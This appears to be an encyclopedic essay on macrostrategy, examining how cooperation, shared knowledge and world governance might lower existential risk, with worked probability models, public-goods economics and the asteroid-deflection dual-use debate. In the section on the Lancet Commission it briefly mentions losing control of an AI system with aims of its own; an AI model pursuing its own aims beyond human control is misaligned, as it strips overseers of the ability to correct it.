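# Cooperation and shared knowledge as means of civilisational survival

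## What the argument claims

Many researchers who study humanity's long-term prospects think civilisation is more likely to survive if people, firms and states cooperate and can use what others have already learned. The claim belongs to macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. EA Forum's *Macrostrategy*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering the field. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks, according to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* describes the work of the institute, which closed in 2024, as including game theory, population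 ethics, the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations) and the impact of future technologies.

Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, brought the subject to general readers with *The Precipice* (2020). The research literature has grown considerably over two decades, as Jehn, Engler and colleagues found in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). Economists have mostly avoided the subject, and in May 2026 the Australian Treasury published a lecture urging them to take extinction risk more seriously.

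Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives what is still the usual definition of an existential risk, one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which no humans survive. The rest covers outcomes that some people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Civilisational collapse means the loss of complex society and much of its technology while some people live on. A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants never recover, so nobody could be certain at the time whether it was one.

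The definition excludes many terrible catastrophes. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and relegates mass suffering on a planetary scale to a lesser class. Apart from the ethical question, the distinction affects how to interpret the evidence. A treaty that averts a famine may save a billion lives and still barely change the chance of extinction, so success in preventing such disasters is only indirect evidence about preventing extinction.

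### The chain from cooperation to survival

In its general form, the argument has three steps. Cooperation, or access to others' knowledge, changes an identifiable mechanism. That change lowers a particular risk. The risk is a large enough part of the total that lowering it raises humanity's chance of survival.

In *The Beginning of History* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), the philosopher William MacAskill says that to escape its present dangers, the world needs, among other things, the ability to detect novel diseases while they can still be contained. For example, doctors in one country might report an unfamiliar pneumonia within days, and laboratories elsewhere could start testing for it while there are only dozens of cases, so that the outbreak dies out before it becomes a global catastrophe.

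Any of the links can fail independently. The doctors may report promptly without any government acting, or governments may stop an outbreak that would never have threatened the species. The surveillance programme may also work as planned but create a new risk of escape because its laboratories now handle more dangerous samples. Anyone who claims that "more cooperation" makes humanity safer needs to explain all three links and the side effects.

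Parties cooperate, in the sense used here, when they act for their joint benefit although each has a private incentive to do otherwise. Fishing boats that keep to a catch limit are cooperating, since every skipper would earn more by cheating. Coordination is the easier task of choosing compatible actions. Ships coordinate when they agree on one radio frequency for distress calls, and no captain then gains by using another. Central control means that an authority makes and enforces the decision, whether or not the parties would have agreed to it. This may require less trust between the parties, but they all have to live with the authority's mistakes.

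Much of the literature uses "coordination" for both of the first two. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes a possible failure to act together on global warming as a coordination failure. By the definitions above it would be a failure of cooperation, because emitters can know about the damage and still profit from causing it. The distinction matters in practice because a meeting and a published standard may be enough to fix a coordination problem, while a cooperation problem usually needs something that changes the incentives, such as inspection, payment or the prospect of dealing with the same people again.

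Shared knowledge also comes in kinds that work differently.

- Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, for instance make a vaccine. It raises what the recipient can do, for good or ill. The danger that comes with spreading true information has a name in this literature, information hazard.
- Warnings are reports that a danger exists. They help only if somebody able to act hears them, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues stress that organisations need a structure through which news of a freshly discovered risk gets to decision-makers. They also point to an awkward side effect of blame: holding people culpable for creating risks discourages the risky activity, but it also gives them a motive to hide what went wrong.
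- Information about what rivals can do changes what each side expects of the other. It might calm a nervous government or push it to hurry.

### How risk compounds

Ord's best-known number is his estimate that humanity faces about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that every later century were as dangerous. With a risk of $r$ per century, the chance of getting through $n$ centuries is

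$$(1 - r)^n$$

With $r = 1/6$ and $n = 10$, the chance of survival is about 16%, so the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is about 84%. Half of all civilisations facing this risk would be gone in under four centuries.

Under the same formula, the value of an improvement depends heavily on whether it lasts. If a new institution permanently halved the risk, to one in twelve per century, the chance of surviving the millennium would rise from 16% to about 42%. If it halved the risk for only one century, the chance would rise to about 18%. A brief gain is worth far more if the danger is also brief, as supporters of the "time of perils" hypothesis believe.

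*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) models the survival of civilisations under nuclear threat, using Earth's documented close calls as its worked case, and estimates an annual hazard of roughly 0.1% to 1% for a civilisation that keeps its weapons on high alert. At a constant 1% a year the median survival time is about 70 years, and at 0.1% it is about 700. The estimate is based on the history of one planet. The hazard seems to have dropped substantially since the Cold War, although the record since then is too short to say much about today's level. The estimate also assumes a fragmented political order, launch-on-warning postures, early-generation warning systems and centralised command. States could change most of these by agreement, and the first link of the argument would depend on such agreements.

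### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the path to extinction into stages, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe that has started grows to a global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery.

Knowing where a risk comes from helps to prevent it. The paper sorts origins by how many people it takes to cause the harm and by what those people know and intend. It puts the line between "few" and "many" at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people.

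| Origin | Who sets it off | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Nobody | A large asteroid | Research and detection |
| Unseen | Few people, unaware of the harm | An unprecedented technology | Horizon scanning, norms of risk management |
| Accident | Few people, who foresaw the possibility | A system fault that starts a nuclear war | Fail-safe design, safety rules, insurance |
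| Malicious | Few people, on purpose | Terrorists who release an engineered virus | Work against extremism, limits on dangerous information |
| Latent | Many people, unaware of the harm | Fossil fuel use before anyone understood the climate | Horizon scanning, warnings that reach decision-makers |
| Commons | Many people, aware of the harm | Continued emissions today | Institutions and customs of cooperation |
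| Conflict | Many people, on purpose | War | Institutions and customs of cooperation |

Cooperation in the strict sense bears most directly on commons and conflict risks, where the parties fail to reach an outcome that would be better for everybody. Natural, unseen and latent risks mainly require knowledge. For malicious risks, the usual advice to share knowledge is reversed, because spreading know-how can enable more people to do the damage. A general recommendation to share more or cooperate more would therefore be wrong for at least some of the risks in this table. The table does not cover how a good policy gets adopted, and governments may still prefer that somebody else pay for it.

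The response layer depends largely on how much time there is to act. Some catastrophes are large from the outset, while others start small and grow, either in a few huge jumps or through a long cascade of moderate steps. An engineered pandemic is a cascade, with each round of infection only somewhat bigger than the one before. That leaves time for warnings to spread and for a laboratory in one country to use a method from another. If a catastrophe is already global when anyone first notices it, there is no time for this, so cooperation has to happen beforehand.

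Cooperation matters even for resilience, the layer where it seems to matter least. It seems to matter less there because people live scattered over the planet, some of them out of contact for months at a time or with several years' food in store, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild. But *No Place to Hide?* (2026), which compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other shocks, finds nowhere that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range of scenarios, but it would still depend on continued international cooperation and trade. Isolation, self-sufficiency, good governance and decentralisation all help, but they often conflict with one another.

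The layers combine by multiplication. Write $p_1$ for the chance that a catastrophe starts, $p_2$ for the chance that it then becomes global, and $p_3$ for the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

With invented values of 20%, 10% and 5% for $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the product is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the product. EA Forum's *Defense in depth* explains that the benefit depends on the relative size of the change, so cutting $p_3$ from 5% to 2.5% does as much good as cutting $p_1$ from 20% to 10%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend substantially on all three layers.

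However, a change to one layer may affect another. A government with great faith in its shelters might take more risk of war, so $p_1$ would rise as $p_3$ fell. Improving one layer can also strengthen another, which is probably the best general reason to take cooperation seriously. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give bad global governance as an example of a risk factor, a condition that would not kill everyone by itself but weakens the defences. If better governance cut each of the three probabilities by a tenth, total risk would fall by 27%.

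### How large the risk is thought to be

The newest official-looking figures come from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The Commission named 17 threats and said that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction this century. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the Commission had no historical record to model, so it relied on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%. These forecasts were already four years old when the Commission presented its findings, which is a long time in AI.

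Anderson sets them beside more recent personal estimates from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, from its chief executive Dario Amodei, and from Elon Musk. The figures do not all measure the same thing:

| Who | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next century | About 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI | 2100 | 0.4% |
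| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction through AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" with AI | No date given | 25% |
| Musk | "Annihilation" through AI | No date given | 20% |

A 2015 study by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, cited by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, shows a similar spread. Its probabilities for different scenarios that could eventually bring about irreversible collapse range from 0.00003% to 5%.

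Even the list of dangers depends on who draws it up and for what purpose. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter before 2100. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) says that the Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026 includes near-Earth asteroids among its five main risks, because it selects risks by their potential harm to large parts of humanity and accepts that their probabilities vary. The Commission's AI heading is also broader than its name. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, "malicious use" covers both bioweapon design and the loss of control over an AI system with aims of its own. In the scheme above, that loss of control would be an accident or an unseen risk and would need a different remedy.

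The Commission ranked threats by yet another measure, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes as the difference in years of healthy life between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat from 2025 to 2100. Anderson reports that obesity accounts for 23 billion such years, compared with roughly 500 million healthy years lost to COVID-19. This is a sensible way to find where policy can do most for health, but the count stops in 2100, so it leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent, which Bostrom and Ord consider most of what is at stake.

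The Commission calls for collective action within and between nations because, it argues, governments acting only for their own populations cannot solve these problems. Its evidence on the size of the threats does not support this claim. Common Dreams reports that the Commission found records of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These are a good reason to worry about nuclear weapons, but they do not show which agreements, if any, would have made such events rarer.

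The value of an agreement also depends on whose estimate of the risk one accepts. An agreement that halved the risk of extinction through AI would add 0.2 percentage points to humanity's chance of reaching 2100 by the superforecasters' estimate, and 1.5 points by the specialists'. People who accept the lower estimate may still favour cooperation for a less direct reason. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the evidence, finds the risk from natural threats extremely low and the risk from human-made ones far more uncertain, and questions whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause human extinction. It still argues for preventing these disasters, because a civilisation that had avoided them would have more resources, more foresight and a better ability to act together when facing a true extinction threat.

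## Why separate actors buy too little safety

A government can accept that a danger is real, know what would reduce it, and still wait for somebody else to pay. Economists explain this by treating protection from a global catastrophe as a public good, which benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Whiteside (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the two usual tests for a public good. One person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and typically nobody can shut others out. The classic example is a lighthouse, whose beam guides every passing ship, including those whose owners never paid for it.

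A national government can tax the shipowners, but no authority can tax states. According to LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required*, a safe climate is a global public good that the world is likely to provide too little of, because each country can benefit without contributing its share and no effective global government exists to stop it.

Suppose a measure costs 30 and brings each of ten equal states a benefit worth 10. A state that bought it alone would lose 20. If all ten split the bill, each would pay 3 and come out 7 ahead, for a total gain of 70. But a state that leaves the other nine to pay keeps its whole 10, so each would prefer that the others pay.

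The measure might still go ahead. Four states could share the cost at 7.5 each and make a net gain of 2.5 each, whereas three would only break even. A club of four is therefore fairly stable, since a member that left would probably end the project and lose its own benefit. It is hard to get four states to volunteer, though, when the other six will get 10 without paying.

### People who cannot pay

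The ten states count only the benefit to their living citizens, which totals 100, but most of the people who would gain are not yet born. If those people would gain 900, the measure is worth 1,000 in total. If it cost 150, all ten governments acting as one would still turn it down, because the cost exceeds the benefit they count. Better cooperation between states therefore does not help with this part of the problem.

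Future people cannot vote, offer to contribute, or threaten to withhold anything. A government can make them pay part of the bill by borrowing, but living voters still decide how the money is spent. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that short election cycles push politicians towards immediate results and that many political systems give unborn generations no formal voice. Some countries have tried to represent them through citizens' assemblies or commissioners. Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

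Living people can choose to pay on behalf of later ones. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* discusses refuges, large shelters whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so an ordinary calculation of national benefit would hardly justify them. But if Americans would give an average of $5 a year each for the sake of the distant future, the US government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects. The evidence that people would pay this much is indirect. In one survey the chapter cites, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

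### How contributions combine

Public goods differ in how much cooperation they need. The examples in *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) include asteroid deflection, polio eradication and climate change, which each represent a different type. The effort of state $i$ is $x_i$, and the protection that everybody gets is $G$.

| Type | Protection | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | $G = \max(x_i)$ | Asteroid defence | One capable state or a small group |
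| Sum of efforts | $G = \sum x_i$ | Cutting emissions | Enough states to cover most emissions |
| Weakest link | $G = \min(x_i)$ | Disease eradication | Every state |

According to another review of *Why Cooperate?*, states will tend to supply too little of a best-shot good because their leaders would rather have another capable country pay. This is true even though such a good seems to need no cooperation, since a single nation may gain more from it than its full cost.

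A standard model of volunteering shows how this can go wrong. Say the asteroid system costs 3 and is worth 10 to each of $n$ states able to build it. Any of them would build it if sure that nobody else would. If they all decide separately and follow the same strategy, each holds back with a probability $q$ that makes building and waiting equally attractive:

$$q^{\,n-1} = \frac{3}{10}$$

The chance that nobody builds is $q^n$, which is 9% with two capable states and about 26% with ten, so adding potential rescuers makes a rescue less likely. This is a fairly mild problem because real governments would talk to each other, especially with an asteroid on its way, and would mostly need to settle who pays.

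Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* calls climate change mitigation the hardest global public good to supply, because no single huge project can deliver it and each country has reason not to contribute even when all the others do. Each tonne of emissions does about the same damage whoever emits it. A country that cuts its own emissions bears the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world.

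With eradication, by contrast, each country gains from taking part so long as all the others do. This makes it closer to coordination than to cooperation, as the previous section defines them, but it can still fail if one country is unable to do its part. *Resources* gives the example of wild poliovirus, which has survived in trouble spots such as the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan. If each of 200 countries independently had a 99% chance of clearing a disease, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 13%. The remedy is often to send money and doctors to struggling countries, where threats or inspections would achieve little.

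Many of the risks that worry macrostrategists mix these types. Ben Harack's Vision of Earth post *Cooperate or perish* treats biological weapons research as a weakest-link problem because one country's programme could endanger everyone, and suggests that AI and nanotechnology may turn out the same way. This seems right for restraint but is wrong for discovery, which is a best-shot problem because one laboratory that invented a reliable safety method could publish it for all the others to use. Controlling a pandemic requires early warning from the countries with the poorest surveillance, a vaccine from whichever developer succeeds first, and vaccination nearly everywhere.

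*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) adds two intermediate types, "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, and counts dike building and atmospheric monitoring among the cases between the extremes. With a weaker-link good, the lowest effort matters most, but extra effort elsewhere still helps. This probably describes disease surveillance better than the pure weakest-link type does. Preventing nuclear war fits the whole scheme poorly, because the restraint of the states with the largest arsenals matters far more than anyone else's, and those states need confidence in each other, which no formula for adding up contributions includes.

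### Asteroid defence and trust

The same gap appears in asteroid defence, a supposedly easy case. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued that a system able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. They thought a proposed $300 million survey was a sensible precaution, since its six telescopes would find over 95% of the threatening objects at least a kilometre across within 30 years. But they opposed building a deflection system before anyone had found an asteroid that needed deflecting.

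In the most widely discussed scheme at the time, a spacecraft would set off a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid, each of 20 megatons or less, and controllers would check the orbit after each one. A single push that changed the asteroid's velocity by more than about one metre per second would break it apart. Someone could use the same technique to steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth, which would be harder, though not by orders of magnitude.

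In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 large asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one a century would pass close enough to be a usable weapon. The survey would have raised the number of known objects towards an estimated 2,000. A catalogue that large is valuable for defence, but with it an attacker might need only a few years to pick an asteroid, alter its orbit and hit the Earth.

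Sagan and Ostro put the chance of finding a civilisation-threatening asteroid on course to hit Earth during the 21st century at about one in 5,000. If a deflection system worked perfectly and misuse would be as bad as a natural impact, building it would make the world safer only if the chance of misuse stayed below one in 5,000 per century, or roughly one in 500,000 per year. They thought the true chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher. Waiting to build the system adds little risk, because a survey should give decades of warning or more. The exception is long-period comets, which would give only a few months' warning. Comets of all kinds may account for up to a quarter of the serious hazard, but a defence against the long-period ones was probably beyond anyone's means.

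The argument is weak on who would carry out such an attack. An asteroid strike takes years to arrange and would devastate the attacker's own country, so it is useless for winning a war. Sagan and Ostro had in mind a tyrant or fanatic bent on mass murder, or incompetent technicians. They admitted that other countries would probably be watching an easily deflected asteroid and might detect the explosions in time. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the danger doesn't deserve much concern. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of misuse, although the threshold it has to exceed is very low.

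Even if the danger is tiny, other governments would have to believe that it is. Sagan and Ostro asked whether every nation would get the orbital data, and whether anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, which an attacker might hide behind the asteroid. They thought it "wildly unrealistic at present" to put the technology under United Nations control or to give it to many countries so that each could check the others. One rich state could therefore pay for the whole system and still leave the rest of the world feeling less safe.

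In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) list the causes of each extinction risk. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they distinguish collective action problems, which lead to an ineffective response, from lack of trust, which can turn a protective measure into an added risk. They also see lack of trust as an obstacle to atmospheric geoengineering. Their remedy is a world system of governance, but the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts it, because paying a state to build a shield solves the collective action problem but may worsen the lack of trust.

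### What a large state would buy anyway

The main objection to the public-goods argument is that some states are large enough to act for their own sake. If four of the ten states in the example merged, the new state would get 40 from a measure that costs 30 and would buy it on its own. The other six would be protected without paying. But the merged state would still refuse a measure that cost 45, even though it would be worth 100 to all the states together.

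Shulman and Thornley test the objection with figures for the United States. They propose that the country spend less than $400 billion over ten years to guard against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and they assume that this would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population would be below 9 billion, so the cut would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save about 181,500 lives on average.

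US agencies already put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. At $7 million per life saved, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit comes to $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the spending is justified even without counting foreign lives or future generations. With less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

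The case depends on the 0.1 points, a judgement that the authors defend as a low bar. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. They put the risk over the decade at 1.85%, based mostly on Toby Ord's estimates, so the package would have to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. If the true risk were a tenth as large, it would have to remove a third, which is a lot to ask. More than nine-tenths of the itemised cost is for biological defences, whereas AI contributes the largest share of the assumed risk, so a finance ministry would want each item justified separately.

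Smaller countries have a much weaker case for acting alone. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued a life at a fifth as much would gain about $26 billion from the same reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive even for the United States alone, but it would be worth buying for a coalition that shared the cost.

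If Shulman and Thornley's numbers are roughly right, free riding between states cannot explain why the United States has not already bought the cheaper package. It spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it ill-suited to the worst threats. Shulman and Thornley suggest domestic reasons. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe might be. A citizen who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, as each state does in the ten-state example, and politicians can expect few votes for it. Shulman and Thornley hope that people who are willing to make sacrifices for others will do the campaigning, and they are encouraged by the growth of environmentalism. They do not explain why a government that neglects safety measures worth the money to its own citizens would keep to a treaty requiring it to spend more.

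### How much unity could add

Thorstad uses the size of large states to limit what unity can achieve. A state with a share $s$ of the world's people counts only that share of the benefit. If all states merged into one actor that cared equally about everyone, the number of people it served would grow by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

Global unity would multiply the incentive to buy safety by 20 for a state with 5% of the world's people. Only India and China are that large, though Thorstad says many nations are. The factor is about 25 for the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, below 7 for India and China, which each have over 15%, and about 1,600 for a country of 5 million. Measured by output instead of population, the factor for the United States is only about four, because it produces roughly a quarter of the world's output and its government may therefore already capture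 about a quarter of what the world would pay for safety.

Thorstad accepts that a twentyfold increase would be substantial. But he is arguing against the time of perils hypothesis, which requires extinction risk to fall permanently to a very low level, and he thinks unity falls short of that by orders of magnitude. His factor measures how much an actor has at stake, however, and risk need not fall in proportion to it. In the ten-state example, unity multiplies the incentive by ten, and the measure goes from not being built at all to being fully built. In other cases the extra money might achieve little. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because precautions overlap. If the risk from an engineered pathogen is 1%, halving the chance that it gets loose lowers the risk to 0.5%, but then halving the chance that an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe lowers it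 only to 0.25%.

The calculation also leaves out risks that states create because they fear each other. Jebari and Adler trace nuclear, biological and AI arms races to security competition between great powers. A government in such a race cannot safely stop, and giving it a larger stake in the world's survival would not change what its rival might do. A settlement that ended the rivalry would remove a source of danger and free a good deal of money. The world spent $2.4 trillion on its militaries in 2023, six times what Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend on catastrophe prevention over ten years.

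## Would global governance make extinction unlikely?

Jebari and Adler argue that the great powers will probably reach a settlement. Their "world system of governance" is a set of global institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state with a monopoly on force, or a union of sovereign countries with shared courts and trade rules, something like the European Union on a global scale.

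The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A world system of governance would weaken the main causes of extinction risk.
- Several leading theories of international relations give reasons to expect such a system, probably within a few centuries.
- Extinction risk will therefore fall if humanity survives until then.

The conclusion is meant to support the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad had complained in *High risk, low reward* that hardly anyone had defended the claim that risk will fall to such a low level.

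### What a world system would change

War is the first risk under the first premise. Only a very large nuclear exchange could threaten the whole species, and only great powers have the arsenals for one. Jebari and Adler doubt that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause a nuclear winter (global cooling from the smoke of burning cities) severe enough to drive humans extinct. War can also spread disease, as it did in the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920.

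Rivalry is dangerous even in peacetime, because governments that fear falling behind take less care. The Soviet bioweapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 one of its sites accidentally released anthrax spores. Distrust also does harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, withheld data, and in some cases spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. A world system could punish such behaviour and compensate countries that bore more than their share of the cost. Bess, of Vanderbilt University, argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI all need global solutions.

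It is therefore plausible that risk would fall, but Jebari and Adler admit that the size of the reduction is hard to predict. In a united world, a laboratory could still leak a pathogen and engineers could still misjudge an AI system. A civil war inside a world state might be as destructive as a war between great powers if the two sides divided the state's nuclear weapons. The definition also concerns relations between states, so it leaves open whether anyone could stop a small group with a dangerous technology.

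### Three theories that predict a united world

Realists start from the fact that no higher authority protects states from each other, so each state puts its own security first. Early realists rejected the idea of a world state, but some reconsidered after the atomic bomb was invented. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with sole control of nuclear weapons. Others reasoned that when even a small state can destroy a large one, governments gain more by submitting to a common power. Nearly eighty years later, neither of Burnham's outcomes has occurred, and several rival states have nuclear weapons. Governments have relied on deterrence instead, which they seem to prefer to giving up their sovereignty.

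Constructivists think that ideas such as honour and status shape what states want. Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable because people want recognition and will sometimes sacrifice their safety to get it. He thinks unequal recognition does not last, because those denied equal recognition resist, and the respect of people they look down on gives the others little satisfaction. As states come to recognise one another, they fight for more limited aims and then band together against the few that still threaten everybody. Any state can still opt out, though, so Wendt thinks the process ends only when a world state can enforce recognition as a right.

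Wendt allows for setbacks, and his argument does not depend on his guess of about 200 years. This makes the theory very hard to test, since a century of rising nationalism would count as a setback. It is also unclear why a world state would satisfy everyone's wish for recognition when so many states have failed to satisfy their own minorities.

Liberals hope that trade, institutions and democracy will prevent war. Trade makes war expensive, and trading partners need courts and common rules to settle their disputes. Robert Keohane adds that institutions make it easier to negotiate treaties and judge other governments' intentions. Institutions are much harder to set up than to maintain, so states tend to keep them. According to democratic peace theory, liberal democracies seldom fight each other, so a world of democracies could largely disarm. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community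 of the 1950s, which pooled the materials for making weapons so that France and Germany could not easily go to war again.

The European example is impressive, but the countries involved had just been through a ruinous war and most of them had a common enemy. Trade alone does not prevent war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Democratic peace would make the world safe only if all the great powers became democracies and stayed that way.

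Jebari and Adler expect one version or another of these theories to come true, but do not choose between them. The three theories predict different outcomes, an empire, a world state and a dense web of treaties, so they are not independent forecasts of the same event. These outcomes would also affect extinction risk differently. Some members of each school expect no such outcome.

### Mearsheimer's objections

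John Mearsheimer, a realist, thinks anarchy is permanent. He argues that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and do little to change them, so no government that values its independence will give real power to a body that its rivals may control. Conquest will not unite the world either, because armies can dominate a region but cannot cross oceans and subdue distant great powers, a limit he calls the "stopping power of water".

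Jebari and Adler leave the first objection to liberal scholars and focus on the oceans. The British Empire came closer to global dominance than any other state but could not control major powers far from Europe. A future power would have nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber weapons, so distance would protect its rivals less.

This is a poor defence of the argument as a whole, though it may be right about oceans. A country that tried to conquer the world today would have to defeat other nuclear powers, and drones that can cross the Pacific would not stop the country on the other side from firing its missiles. If unity comes through conquest, humanity has to survive the kind of war that a world system is supposed to prevent. Peaceful unification avoids that danger, but Mearsheimer's first objection casts doubt on it.

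### What permanent safety is worth

It matters a great deal whether risk will fall, because the answer changes the value of surviving this century. Thorstad shows this with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Let each century of human life have value $v$, and let the risk of extinction in each century be $r$. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

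$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of one in six, the future is worth five centuries. Now suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. Every term loses one factor of $(1-r)$:

$$V' = v\left[1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{v}{r}$$

$$V' - V = \frac{v}{r} - \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = v$$

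The gain is exactly one century, whatever the risk. At a risk of one in six, the future grows from five centuries to six, and at 1% it grows from 99 to 100. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result. Suppose risk is $r$ this century and a much lower $r_l$ in every century afterwards. Anyone who gets through this century then has a future worth $v/r_l$, counting the present century, so removing this century's risk adds

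$$\frac{v}{r_l} - (1-r)\frac{v}{r_l} = \frac{r}{r_l}\,v$$

With $r = 1/6$ and $r_l = 0.1\%$, that is about 167 centuries.

If the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, the gain from removing the first century's risk is

$$v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + r(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The second part is the important one, and it shrinks quickly as $N$ grows, because humanity probably won't survive a long dangerous period even if it survives this century. For a risk of one in six during that period, the gains in centuries are:

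| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 2 centuries | 14 | 139 | 1,389 |
| 5 centuries | 9 | 81 | 804 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 33 | 324 |
| 20 centuries | 1.5 | 6 | 53 |

The results also assume that later centuries are worth the same as this one. Even at a constant risk of one in six per century, removing this century's risk would be worth six times the value of this century if the value of a century grew in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 66 times if it grew with the square of that number. Thorstad accepts that growth strengthens the case for prevention, but growth strengthens it far more when risk is already low.

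To get the gain of 167, a world system would have to cut the risk per century from about 17% to 0.1%, a reduction of 99.4%. Removing 90% of the risk would be a great achievement, yet the gain would be only ten centuries. Jebari and Adler give no reason to expect 99.4%. They think their argument shows that the next centuries, and perhaps millennia, are likely to be survivable, but they do not extend it to a billion years, so their claim is much weaker than the one believers in a vast future need.

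A smaller cut in the risk of extinction can still be well worth having. If a world system permanently halved the risk per century, from one in six to one in twelve, the expected future would grow from five centuries to eleven.

People have also given reasons other than governance for expecting risk to fall, but Thorstad finds them unconvincing too. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would produce such a steep drop. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates that all natural risk is only about one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel there.

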